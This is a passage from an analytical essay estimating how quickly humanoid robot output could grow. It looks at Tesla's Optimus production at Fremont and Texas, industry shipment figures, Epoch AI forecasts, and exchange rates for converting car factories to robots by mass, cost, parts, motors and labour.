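The latest news has not changed this timetable. At the annual meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk said he expected a useful Optimus, made at scale, around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). The target for Fremont is still a million robots a year, as EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports. Musk did not say how many robots would count as "at scale", as Hale (2026) also noted in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*. A few thousand a week would fit that description but still be far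 below the line's designed rate.

### Musk's explanation for the slow start

Musk told investors in July that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any product Tesla had made before, because every part of it is new. When Tesla began making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors, windscreens and body panels from established suppliers and concentrate on the motors and batteries. For Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself. He expected output to follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off near capacity, and he warned that the first stretch would be long and flat.

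Production starts slowly because a robot can't be finished with any part missing, so the scarcest part sets the pace for the whole line. Musk says Optimus has about 10,000 parts. If each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of running short in a given week, the line would be short of at least one part in 63% of weeks. A carmaker launching a new model has mostly proven suppliers and can concentrate on the few doubtful parts, but at Fremont nearly every part is doubtful at first.

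Karn Budhiraj, who works on Tesla's supply chain, described the same difficulty with supply on the July call. He said suppliers were investing in metal injection moulding, which forms small parts from metal powder, and in flexible printed circuits, and he contrasted these with the traditional vehicle supply chain. Tesla designs the robot's power electronics and circuit boards and has suppliers make them. It plans to do more of this work itself for the next version, Optimus 4. Musk says Tesla must also build its own chip plant or run short of AI chips.

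"No supply chain" is still an exaggeration. Chinese companies already make robot components, and Tesla was auditing suppliers in China in September, according to Zhou (2026) in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, an issue of the newsletter China Tech Bite. Tesla lacks companies that can make its unusual designs to its standards and in the numbers it wants. The Information supports this narrower claim, reporting that suppliers have been unable to maintain quality at volume. Tesla therefore created part of the problem by choosing unusual designs. A carmaker that built a simpler robot from catalogue parts would have an easier start, though its suppliers would also have to grow enormously to equip a million robots a year.

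The reported faults are mostly in the robot itself. The hands break, and on the October call a Tesla engineer said the hand was one of the most difficult parts of the hardware and the custom gears still raised reliability concerns. Musk said the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet withstand constant wear, and that a robot's skin cannot heal as a person's does. Tesla also has to make sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use. Musk noted in July that a 70 kg robot that fails in the field has to be carried away because it has no wheels. The AI is also unfinished, and Musk said in October that Tesla was still working through problems with the AI's architecture.

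The Information also reported misaligned parts on the assembly line. That is a more ordinary manufacturing fault, and the former car workers should be good at correcting it. They can do less about a design that keeps changing. Each time the engineers alter a gear or a finger, somebody has to change the tools that make it, the fixture that holds it during assembly and the test that checks it, and the supplier has to prove again that its process works.

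Musk now tells investors to expect this. When asked on a Tesla call when Optimus production would start, he offered to "inject some reality into the situation" and explained at length why production lines take time to set up, according to Wayt's *Elon Musk Strikes Unusually Cautious Tone on Tesla Call* in The Information. At the December meeting he said that manufacturing the robot at scale was at least ten times as hard as designing it, according to 中财网. He has an interest in lowering expectations after so many missed dates, but the faults that The Information reported independently also suggest that production is difficult.

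### An ordinary ramp, or a new factory in an old building?

A line running at about 2% of its designed rate could be early in an ordinary ramp-up, or its low output could be evidence that little of a car line is useful for making robots.

Tesla's history supports the first interpretation. It began making the Model 3 in July 2017, aiming to reach 5,000 a week by the end of the year. It built 260 in the first three months and 2,425 in the next three, about 190 a week, or 4% of the target rate. It reached 5,000 in the last week of June 2018, six months late. Between the autumn of 2017 and that week, output doubled about every seven weeks. Musk's timetable for Optimus requires slower growth, with output doubling every ten weeks. But the Model 3 had established suppliers for many of its parts, and its design was largely settled. The Cybercab, which went into production in the second quarter of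 2026, also started far below its listed capacity.

The low output so far is therefore weak evidence about converting car factories. A new factory would have the same trouble with the hands, gears and AI, and a car plant launching an equally unfamiliar car would also start slowly. If this is an ordinary production ramp, output should rise steeply in 2027 once Tesla settles the design. If output stays near 1,000 robots a week long after that, the most likely cause will be a shortage of parts.

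The second interpretation has better evidence behind it. Tesla had a complete car factory, a strong wish to save time and engineers who knew the equipment well, yet it cleared out the old line and installed new machinery. Musk's remark that everything on the robot is new explains why. A line that moves car bodies between stations to weld, paint and fit them out is little use for making a machine that weighs as much as a person and consists largely of small joints. Suppliers create most of a car's value, and by Tesla's own account they did not carry over well either.

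Tesla's production ramp looks ordinary, but the factory seems mostly new, which matters more for the billion-robot estimate. In setting a conversion efficiency, Todd assumes that closing a car line releases robot-making capacity. At Fremont, the closure released floor space and skilled people, but the capacity came from new equipment and new suppliers. How fast other carmakers could follow would therefore depend on how quickly the world can build such equipment and develop such suppliers. One line at one company is a small sample, and Tesla, which likes to design its own parts, may have replaced more than a thriftier carmaker would. But Tesla is better placed than most because it already makes electric cars, battery cells and AI software, while many carmakers still build mainly petrol engines and gearboxes.

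### The Texas plant

Tesla is building its larger Optimus factory in Texas as a separate building north of the existing car factory, rather than converting a car line. The plant will make Optimus 4. According to Zhou, who drew on aerial footage, work began on a cleared site at the end of March 2026, and by September most of the main steel frame was up and builders were pouring concrete on several floors. Electrek reported in April that Musk expects production to begin around the summer of 2027.

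Tesla began work in Texas before the Fremont line had closed, so the choice does not show that it was disappointed with conversion. It also had no other idle car line to convert. Tesla delivered more vehicles in the second quarter of 2026 than in any previous second quarter, had its largest order backlog since 2023 and was trying to raise production at all its factories.

Ten million robots a year would mean one every three seconds, and would equal about a tenth of the number of vehicles the world makes each year. Tesla's second-quarter report lists the Texas plant, like Fremont at the time, as under construction, with no capacity figure. The ten million is best understood as the size of the site Tesla has in mind, since the company still needs the equipment, parts and buyers for that many robots.

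Comparing the two plants gives a rough idea of how much time an existing building saves. Fremont went from its last luxury cars to its first production-quality robots in about five and a half months. Texas should take about 15 months from starting construction to starting production, if it keeps to Musk's schedule. Some of the nine or ten months' difference must come from the Texas plant's much greater size. Each plant must then ramp up production, for which Musk allows a year or more at Fremont alone.

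## The case that robot output must grow from its own small base

At Fremont, Tesla could reuse a building and a workforce but needed new equipment and new suppliers. If that is typical, the robot industry will have to grow much like other young industries, and a forecast should start from the number of humanoids it makes now. That number is tiny compared with a billion, so the forecast depends mostly on how fast output can double and how long it can keep doubling.

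### Humanoid output in 2025 and 2026

Research firms' counts of humanoids for 2025 range from about 13,000 to about 18,000. The lower figure is Omdia's, reported in Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026), and CGTN (2026) attributes the higher one to IDC. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026) gives a figure between them.

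Output should more than triple in 2026. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Smart Analytics Global, a fourth research firm, projects 60,000 (TechNode, 2026). A reasonable estimate is about 55,000, which is 3.4 times the 2025 figure, or a doubling roughly every seven months. These are mostly counts of shipments, so they may miss robots that makers keep for themselves, as Tesla does.

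Nobody has an exact number for humanoid robot output. The table compares three counts for the first half of 2026, from Smart Analytics Global, Counterpoint Research (2026), and IDC (reported in Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, are both Chinese.

| Research firm | All makers | AgiBot | Unitree | Everyone else |
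|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | 22,000 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,300 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

IDC has the highest total because it credits the smaller makers with about twice as many robots as the other two firms do. Chinese industry bodies give even higher figures. One claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 in those six months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Another claims over 40,000, as Tao and Zhang (2026) report in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*. Differing definitions of "humanoid" may explain part of the spread, since Counterpoint's count includes Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels.

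Many of these machines are also much smaller than the 80 kg robot in Todd's calculation. By IDC's count, only 1,300 of the 5,200 humanoids that AgiBot shipped in 2025 were full-size.

Few of these robots do ordinary work. IDC found that about 69% of first-half shipments went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 83.8% a year earlier. In Counterpoint's figures, 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, a total of about 4,000 robots in six months. Most of those are in pilot projects, according to a Counterpoint analyst in Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Smart Analytics Global's figure of more than 70% for "industrial and commercial" uses could include robots rented out to dance at shopping centres.

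### Epoch AI's growth rates

The most detailed forecast that starts from the robot industry's own output is Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. They forecast in two ways, one based on how fast robot output is growing and how much past surges in demand sped up other industries, and the other on how long new factories take and how many robots the present supply of each part could equip.

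| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept growing at the same pace, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière call this extrapolation much more speculative than those for other robots, for two reasons. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is far easier than going from 500,000 to a million. And most buyers have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so their purchases are weak evidence of demand for robots that can work. They trust the quadruped trend more because customers buy quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance.

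They still give the humanoid trend some weight. Humanoids are growing faster than many products did at a similar stage, and their makers have so far invested little in automated lines. The 2026 counts show another year of growth at nearly the same rate. Growth may have slowed slightly during the year. Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is about 45% above its quarterly average for the first half, which implies a doubling time of about eight months.

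### The doubling arithmetic

The time needed to reach any level of output follows from the starting point and the doubling time:

years = doubling time in years × log₂(target ÷ starting output)

Growing from the 2025 figure of 16,000 to a billion a year is a 62,500-fold increase, which takes about 16 doublings (log₂(62,500) is 15.9). The table also starts from the 2026 estimate of 55,000.

| Growth rate | 16,000 to a billion | 55,000 to a billion | 55,000 to 100 million |
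|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3 years | 48 years | 42 years | 32 years |
| Doubling every year | 16 years | 14 years | 11 years |
| Doubling every 9 months | 12 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| Doubling every 6 months | 8 years | 7 years | 5.4 years |
| Tenfold every year | 4.8 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

The disputed counts hardly affect how long this would take. If the true figure for 2026 were 100,000 instead of 55,000, the industry would be less than one doubling closer to the target. Lowering the target to 100 million removes only 3.3 doublings. Changing the growth rate moves the date by decades.

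Market researchers expect growth to slow to about one doubling a year. IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030 implies a doubling every 13 months from the 2026 estimate, and at that rate output would reach a billion a year around 2041. But these forecasts have been rising quickly. In April, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecast 510,000 for 2030. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 midway through the year, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

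### What a surge in demand could do

All these growth rates come from a period when humanoids could do little useful work. Denain and Rivière therefore ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual jobs and money stopped being a constraint. They look at how much past shocks sped up growth. American fighter-plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly multiplier rose by a factor of 2.2. For Soviet tanks, the multiplier rose from 1.32 to 1.91, a factor of about 1.4. They apply this range, 1.4 to 2.2, to robot growth.

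Their example has the shock arriving at the end of 2027, when they expect the world to be making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling that every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 gives 3.5-fold growth, and by 2.2 gives 5.5-fold. Three years at those rates would bring output to between 9 and 34 million a year, which they round to 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

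The upper end of the range looks too high. It needs three years of 5.5-fold annual growth, and the fastest case Denain and Rivière list, American synthetic rubber during the Second World War, grew 4.65-fold a year. The range also leaves out their slowest case, small camera-guided drones used in Ukraine, whose yearly multiplier rose only from 1.11 to 1.32. But they point out that robots that could replace most manual labour would be worth far more to buyers than any product on the list.

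The wartime figures also include some conversion, because American car plants switched to making military vehicles. So although this forecast starts from the robot industry's own output, part of its growth rate comes from an earlier conversion of the car industry.

### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière's second method gives lower numbers. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China if cost is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. They estimate that refitting a US car plant would take 6 to 10 months, citing a Ford plant in Louisville that switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. Conversion would therefore save a year or more in the West but little or no time in China, where companies make about 95% of the world's humanoids. Ford's plant went on making vehicles, so it is a weaker precedent than Tesla's changeover at Fremont, which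 was slightly faster.

They also estimate how much floor space robots need. RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory belonging to the American company Agility, makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year and aims to make 10,000. If it reached 60% of that target, it would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, so a converted car plant would have room to make roughly one robot for each car it used to make, compared with 9.4 in Todd's calculation. Across the whole car industry, that would be 87 million robots a year. This figure is uncertain because it depends on a target that RoboFab is far from meeting, and because Tesla plans to make ten robots at Fremont for every car the old line could make.

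In the Epoch AI analysis, the supply of gear reducers limits humanoid production more than space or labour does. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them. The world makes about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, in which small gears circle a central one, and 2 million cycloidal ones. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid uses six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, so the supply of either type is enough for only 500,000 robots a year. There are enough harmonic reducers for 1 million robots a year, torque sensors and precise encoders for 1.25 million, planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and servo motors for 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are far more plentiful.

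These ceilings assume that robot makers get the world's whole supply of parts that other industries also need. They also assume a fairly simple robot, and dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers in each one. However, suppliers can expand. Making reducers requires micrometre tolerances but not clean rooms, and existing plans should raise output about fourfold by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a surge in demand.

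They conclude that, with a shock at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible and think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. From 10 million, annual output would still have to double 6.6 times to reach a billion.

### Lee and Cotra on mass production

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a first prototype with all the physical abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. He doesn't think such a prototype is close. He was speaking with Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk about when AI could keep itself going without any people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than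 not within ten years, while Lee's median is 50 years.

Lee bases his argument on machines he has reported on. Six years earlier, he visited a university where the company Starship was running delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he knows of no missing hardware breakthrough that would explain this. He suspects that the causes are a mixture of repair costs, the human labour needed for maintenance and thin profits. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects them to take years more to spread.

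Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid bodies a year. She leans towards thinking that poor AI, more than poor hardware, keeps them from being useful. If so, better AI could put the existing robots to work at once, and production would already be well past the prototype stage. She also asked Lee whether one should simply extrapolate the trend, as people do for solar panels and batteries, if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year.

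Lee accepted that manufacturing costs become predictable once production is growing, but said that reliability does not. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not worth buying, however many the factory can make. Poor reliability also limits the number of robots in service. If each lasted a month, making a billion a year would keep only about 83 million in service.

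Lee's range of 10 to 20 years is less pessimistic than it sounds. It refers to the number of robots in use, which can be larger than a year's output. If the period began now, with output at 55,000 robots a year, output would have to double every nine months to two years. IDC's forecast implies a doubling time within those limits. Lee and Cotra therefore disagree more about whether the expansion has begun than about how fast factories can expand.

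He also said that a rapid take-off in the number of humanoids, "even if they're not amazing", would change his mind. He thought cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned some machines with bigger knobs. The growth in 2026 partly meets this test. It would be stronger evidence if the robots were working in warehouses for years at a time, since frequent repairs are acceptable in a laboratory or a theme park.

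### How far past growth is a guide

The slow growth of industrial arms is poor evidence that humanoid output would grow slowly, because makers seem to have built about as many arms as customers would buy. They have had decades to find buyers, and after a long plateau, output growth picked up again in the 2010s when China's factories wanted more arms. Demand would be much higher for a general-purpose robot that paid for itself in months.

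The fast growth of humanoids is also weak evidence, because robot makers have so far drawn on parts factories that already existed. Denain and Rivière estimate that today's reducer supply could equip 500,000 humanoids a year, 3.2 doublings above the 2026 level. At the present pace, output would reach that level in 2028. The other 11 doublings to a billion would need new capacity for reducers, and soon for sensors, screws and motors. For humanoid output to double every six months, the makers of those parts would then have to double their output just as quickly, which would require ordering grinding machines and training operators well in advance.

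But the robot industry can also draw on money, workers and suppliers from outside it, as AgiBot did. The company was founded in February 2023 and had made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). AgiBot describes a working prototype, a design fit for mass production and a supply chain as separate challenges, which supports Lee's view that a working prototype is only a beginning.

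Car suppliers could provide the same kind of outside help on a much larger scale. If they could supply parts for ten million robots a year, that would match 7.5 doublings of the robot industry's 2026 output. The argument that output must grow from a small base is therefore strongest for parts that car suppliers cannot make, and weakest for parts they could make with their existing machines.

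## Exchanging cars for robots by mass, money, parts and motors

If suppliers could make ten robots with the effort that now goes into one car, converting them would transform robot output. If they could make only one, the whole car industry would produce about 90 million robots a year. Todd's figure of 9.4 robots per car comes from holding mass constant and allowing for a 50% loss. He could equally have held constant the money spent, the number of parts or motors, or the hours of work. The arithmetic is the same each time:

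robots per car = amount in one car ÷ amount in one robot

Multiplying the result by 90 million vehicles, the count Todd used, gives the yearly robot output if every car factory in the world switched to robots. These figures are exchange rates rather than forecasts, because they leave out continued demand for cars and the plants that could not convert.

### Mass

A 1,500 kg car weighs as much as 18.75 robots of 80 kg or 25 robots of 60 kg. The mass of 90 million cars a year therefore equals that of 1.69 to 2.25 billion robots. Todd's 50% conversion efficiency halves these figures, to between 9.4 and 12.5 robots per car and between 0.84 and 1.13 billion robots a year.

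Converting cars to robots by mass overestimates the number of robots, because much of a car's weight is pressed steel, glass and cast metal, which are cheap per kilogram. A press can form a body panel in seconds, but a humanoid has few such large, simple parts, and much of its weight is in the motors, gears and bearings of its joints. A kilogram of robot therefore takes more work to make than a kilogram of car, and prices give a rough idea of how much more.

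### Money

Shulman said on Patel's podcast that the car industry's revenue is more than $2 trillion a year, and $3 trillion is a reasonable upper figure. Divided among 90 million vehicles, that is $22,000 to $33,000 each. This revenue pays for nearly everything that goes into a car, including the suppliers' labour and machinery, so it roughly measures the resources that closing the car factories would free.

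A price of $25,000 for a capable humanoid is in the middle of Roland Berger's range for 2035. It is also the top of Musk's estimate of what an Optimus will cost to make at a million a year, which Basenor's *Tesla's Optimus Chief Confirms Staggering 10 Million Robot Target* gives as $20,000 to $25,000. At that price, the car industry's revenue would pay for:

$2 trillion ÷ $25,000 = 80 million robots a year

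$3 trillion ÷ $25,000 = 120 million robots a year

This is 0.9 to 1.3 robots per car, and around a tenth of Todd's total. For the same money to buy a billion robots, the price per robot would have to fall to between $2,000 and $3,000.

At present costs, the car industry's revenue would buy far fewer robots. The consulting firm McKinsey, in *Humanoid robots: Crossing the chasm from concept to commercial reality*, puts the cost of today's prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000, which would limit the number to 4 to 20 million a year. McKinsey attributes this cost to overengineered subsystems and immature supply chains, and thinks it must fall to $20,000 to $50,000 before humanoids can compete with human workers in most sectors. Unitree already sells humanoids for less than $10,000. The same revenue would buy at least 200 to 300 million of them, but McKinsey notes that they can carry almost nothing.

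Prices also suggest a value for Todd's conversion efficiency. A car costs about $15 to $22 per kilogram, while an 80 kg robot at $25,000 costs about $310 per kilogram, or 14 to 21 times as much. If those prices reflect the work and materials involved, the conversion efficiency is 5% to 7%, not the 50% Todd guessed. That is close to the bottom of the range implied by his later estimate of 100 million to one billion robots a year.

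Shulman mentioned a $50,000 robot in the same conversation, and at that price his $2 trillion gives 40 million robots, not a billion. The savings he expected from AI would make cars cheaper too, so the exchange rate improves only if robot costs fall faster than car costs.

Robots would probably get cheaper faster than cars because they are newer. Todd assumed a 20% fall in cost with each doubling of output. Going from a million robots a year to a billion takes about ten doublings, so a robot that cost $25,000 at a million a year would cost $25,000 × 0.8¹⁰ = $2,700 at a billion. The billion robots would cost $2.7 trillion, which is within the car industry's revenue. If the cost fell by only 10% with each doubling, each robot would still cost $8,700 at a billion a year, and the total would be $8.7 trillion. At that rate of decline, $2 trillion to $3 trillion would pay for 175 to 280 million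 robots a year.

So a billion robots could eventually cost no more than the cars they replaced. But the price would be low because factories were making robots in enormous numbers, so it cannot explain how they would reach those numbers. Buyers might also spend far more on useful robots than they now spend on cars. The extra money would pay for new factories, which would add to what the converted car industry could make.

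### Parts

A typical car has about 30,000 parts, "counting every last screw", according to *#15 Hiroki Tanaka, a master of high-precision body assembly*, an article in Toyota's magazine, Toyota Times. Musk's figure for Optimus is 10,000 parts. By part count, then, one car is equivalent to three robots, which gives 270 million robots a year.

The two numbers count different things, however. Musk told investors in April that Optimus has 10,000 unique parts, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* also uses "unique" in reporting the July call. Twenty identical screws count as one unique part, so Optimus, which has many identical screws and bearings, must have more than 10,000 parts in total. If each unique part appears three times on average, the robot has 30,000 parts,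 as many as a car, and the ratio falls to one. A car also has far fewer than 30,000 unique parts, so by that count the robot may be more complicated.

The total number of parts affects how much suppliers must make and assemblers must put together. The number of unique parts matters most before production starts, because each one needs its own design, tools, tests and supplier. Musk said in July that the difficulty of the ramp is "proportionate to the newness of the parts", quoted in PYMNTS's *Tesla Says Optimus Is the First Robot That Learns by Watching*.

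Part counts also depend on where the parts are counted, because most of a car's parts reach the assembly line already built into larger units. McKinsey recommends that robot makers do something similar by combining each joint's motor, gearbox, sensor and electronics in a sealed module. A company that bought complete joints would have far fewer parts to fit, but its supplier would still have to make and assemble everything inside them. Part counts also ignore how hard each part is to make, so a washer counts as much as a finger gear.

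### Motors and joints

Comparing motors is more relevant, because a humanoid consists largely of moving joints. A typical car has about 25 electric motors according to Clemson University's *Electric Motors in Automobiles*, or about 40 according to Schweber's *How many electric motors are in a vehicle?* (2023). Schweber's figure excludes the motors that drive an electric car's wheels, and it can double in premium cars. A luxury car can have as many as 120 motors, according to the trade magazine *Assembly*.

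Optimus appears to have 78 actuators. The fan site TeslaMagz reports 28 in the body, within the range of 25 to 35 that Roland Berger gives for humanoids in general. According to TeslaMagz, a Tesla patent describes 25 more in each forearm to move the fingers. Tesla may not build exactly what the patent describes, but the robot catalogue Humanoid.guide lists 80 degrees of freedom for Optimus, which suggests a similar number of actuators.

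With 25 to 40 motors in a car and 78 actuators in a robot, each car would supply motors for only 0.3 to 0.5 robots, and the world's cars would supply enough for 29 to 46 million robots a year. If the robot had the same 28 body actuators but very simple hands, each car would supply enough for 0.9 to 1.4 robots, or 80 to 129 million a year worldwide. Making a billion robots like Optimus a year would take 78 billion actuators, about 22 times the number of motors in 90 million cars at Schweber's count.

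Even these ratios are generous, because most car motors do much easier jobs than a robot's joints. Schweber cites a petrol minivan owner who counted more than 30 motors, including six for adjusting the front seats, eight for heating and air conditioning, and three in the CD changer. A window motor only has to move a pane of glass a few times a day, while a knee motor has to control force and position continuously for hours. The nearest equivalent on the minivan list is the single power-steering motor, which must respond smoothly to the driver. If only that motor counted, it would take 28 cars to supply the motors for one robot's body, and the world's cars would supply enough for about 3.2 million robots.

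That last figure underestimates what the industry could do, because a supplier of window motors could use its staff and some of its equipment to make better motors for robots. But these would be a new product, so the number of window motors it used to ship would be a poor guide to how many it could make.

Hands are the clearest example of why mass is a misleading measure. Drew reported in *Why Hands Are a Handful for Tesla's Humanoid Robots*, an article in The Information, that Tesla left some mostly complete Optimus robots unused because they had no hands or lower forearms. By weight those robots were nearly finished, but they could not do any manual work. 易 reported that by October the design of most of the robot's electromechanical systems was nearly settled, but the design of the hand was not.

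Car suppliers may not be the best source of such small motors. The Next Web notes that Chinese robot makers can get actuators and precision motors from the smartphone supply chain. A ratio of robots to cars leaves out that supply, so the ratio may be too low for companies that can use those parts.

### Labour

In May 2026 Tesla showed a video of its Fremont robot line with two targets on the screen, a million robots a year and 12,000 jobs, according to Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla shares first look at Optimus pilot production line in Fremont Factory*. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, that comes to 24 hours of work per robot:

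12,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 24

Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 120,000 people could make ten million humanoids a year, which is 8 to 24 hours of work per robot. Toyota takes a little over 21 hours to build a car, according to MotorBiscuit's *How long does it take Toyota to make a car?* At these rates, the world's car factories could make 0.9 to 2.6 robots in place of each car, or 79 to 236 million robots a year.

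This is the weakest of the comparisons. Toyota's 21 hours may be the time a car spends in the factory rather than the hours people work on it, and Tesla's 12,000 jobs may include engineers and managers. The car figure also leaves out most of the suppliers' work. Machine time would be a better way to compare parts such as gears and screws, which people spend little time handling, but robot makers rarely publish it.

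### The exchange rates compared

The table gives each result as if every plant were converted. It also includes two rates based on floor space, one from Tesla's plan for Fremont and one from Epoch AI's calculation for Agility's RoboFab.

| What stays constant | In one car | In one robot | Robots per car | Robots a year from 90 million cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, with no losses | 1,500 kg | 60 to 80 kg | 19 to 25 | 1.7 to 2.3 billion |
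| Mass, at Todd's 50% efficiency | 750 kg usable | 60 to 80 kg | 9.4 to 12.5 | 0.84 to 1.1 billion |
| Money, at a mature price | $22,000 to $33,000 | $2,000 to $3,000 | 7 to 17 | 0.7 to 1.5 billion |
| Money, at a price expected for 2035 | $22,000 to $33,000 | $25,000 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 80 to 120 million |
| Money, at the cost of today's prototypes | $22,000 to $33,000 | $150,000 to $500,000 | 0.04 to 0.2 | 4 to 20 million |
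| Parts, if Optimus has 10,000 in total | 30,000 | 10,000 | 3 | 270 million |
| Parts, if each unique part appears three times | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1 | 90 million |
| Motors, for the body only | 25 to 40 | 28 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 80 to 129 million |
| Motors, for the body and hands | 25 to 40 | 78 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 29 to 46 million |
| Power-steering motors, for the body only | 1 | 28 | 0.04 | 3.2 million |
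| Assembly labour | 21 hours | 8 to 24 hours | 0.9 to 2.6 | 79 to 236 million |
| Floor space, in Tesla's plan | 1 space | 0.1 space | 10 | 900 million |
| Floor space, at Agility's target | 1 space | About 1 space | About 1 | About 90 million |

Only the comparisons using mass, Tesla's use of floor space or a very low price give close to a billion robots. Several of the others give about one robot per car. These estimates do not fully confirm one another, because labour is part of the price and the labour and floor-space figures rely on targets that no robot factory has met. But they measure fairly different things, so their rough agreement is some evidence that one robot per car is a better starting point than ten.

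### Tesla's ratio and Todd's

Tesla plans to make a million robots a year at Fremont in the space used for 100,000 cars. That is ten robots per car, close to Todd's 9.4, so the plan might seem to support the higher figure.

The two ratios agree only because of the weights assumed for the robot and the car. Todd assumed an 80 kg robot and a 1,500 kg car, but Robozaps, a robotics blog, lists Optimus at 57 kg. At that weight, Tesla's million robots would total 57 million kg, only 38% of the 150 million kg that the old line's 100,000 cars would total at Todd's weight. The Model S and X are heavier than average, and at 2,000 kg each the share falls to 29%. Humanoid.guide lists Optimus at 52 kg, and Musk spoke of a 70 kg robot in July, but neither weight changes the result much. With a 57 kg robot and a 2,000 kg car, Todd's formula gives 17.5 robots per car, compared with 10 in Tesla's plan.

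The ratio of ten also depends on using Tesla's listed capacity for the old line instead of the line's actual output. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, says the space had been producing about 40,000 cars a year, which makes 25 robots per car. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) shows that the company built 53,900 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in 2025. Some of those were Cybertrucks, so the ratio to actual output must be at least 18.5.

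The comparison also rests on a guess and a target. Todd guessed the 50%, and at 25% his ratio would have been 4.7. Tesla has not explained how it arrived at a million robots a year, and at the rate it was reportedly producing them in August, the line would make only 0.15 to 0.25 robots for each car it could previously make. The target looks ambitious next to Musk's pay deal, part of which, according to The Next Web, depends on delivering a million robots within a decade. The Fremont line is meant to be able to make that many in one year.

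The Fremont ratio mostly reflects floor space. A robot is much smaller than a car, so a building could plausibly hold equipment to assemble ten times as many robots as cars. But most of the parts come from elsewhere, and the robot line would need far more of them than the car line did. The next table compares the two lines at full capacity, using Toyota's hours and Schweber's figure of 80 motors per car, which is for premium models.

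| Needed each year | 100,000 cars | 1 million robots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 150 million kg | 57 million kg | 0.4 times |
| Parts | 3 billion | At least 10 billion | At least 3 times |
| Motors or actuators | 8 million | 78 million | 10 times |
| Assembly work | 2.1 million hours | 24 million hours | 11 times |

The new line would need less metal than the old one, but about ten times as many motors and much more labour. It would probably cost more to supply as well. Even if the old line's cars sold for $100,000 each, 100,000 of them would bring in $10 billion a year, while a million robots would cost $20 billion to $25 billion to make by Musk's estimate. Tesla can replace each car with ten robots only by bringing in resources from elsewhere. One company can do that for one factory, but if every carmaker tried it at once, they would compete for the same motors, gears and workers.

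### Early, growing and mature production

The right measure changes as production develops. During a launch, the number of unique parts and the supply of the scarcest one matter most. Musk said in April that it was "literally impossible to predict" how many robots Tesla would make in 2026, because the robot had 10,000 unique parts and the production line was entirely new. At this stage, giving up more car production hardly increases robot output. Closing a second car line in 2026 would have given Tesla more floor space and workers, but no more working robot hands.

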